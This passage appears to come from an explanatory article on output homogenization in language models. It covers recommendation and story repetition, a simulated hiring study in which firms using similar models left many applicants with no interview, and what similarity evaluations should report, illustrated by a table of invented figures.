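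Recommendations are harder to judge. One person asking which car to buy may want a consistent answer, but if millions of people get the same recommendation, a single language model can influence the whole market. Repetition can also be a problem in stories. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, and by default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Any one of these stories is unobjectionable, but a large set of them leaves out many people. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context, so evaluators should say which differences matter and to whom.

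Similar decisions can also harm people when many organisations rely on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants at random. Some applicants may have suited the job poorly, and good recruiters would have agreed to reject them, so 0.3% is too low a baseline. But if the models all wrongly rank an applicant low, applying to another firm won't help.

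### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation needs separate figures for quality and for each kind of similarity, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The numbers below are invented and describe a model that answers both open-ended and factual questions.

| Measure | Result | Reference level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality | 8.0 | 7.6 for people's answers to the same prompts |
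| Same-question similarity, open-ended prompts | 0.85 | 0.71 for answers to the same prompt with different ideas |
| Cross-question similarity, factual questions | 0.19 | 0.12 for people's answers to the same questions, at similar length |
| Within-category similarity, hallucinated answers | 0.30 | 0.19 for unrelated answers from the same matched set |

This model writes better answers than people on average, but it repeats ideas more than the prompts require. Its factual answers also have similarities that people's answers don't, and its hallucinated answers are the most alike. The similarity of correct answers should appear beside the figure for hallucinated ones, to show whether hallucinated answers are also more alike than correct ones.

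Evaluators should report average similarity alongside the share of unusable answers and, for open-ended prompts, the number of different ideas among the usable ones. For factual questions, they should also report how often repeated answers are right or wrong, since high similarity among answers to the same question could mean either.

Every similarity figure also needs the encoder's exact name, the sampling settings, the typical answer length, and an interval based on questions instead of pairs. If models did the judging, the report should give their accuracy on a human-checked sample and the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend also using such a sample to choose the voting method before applying it to new answers.
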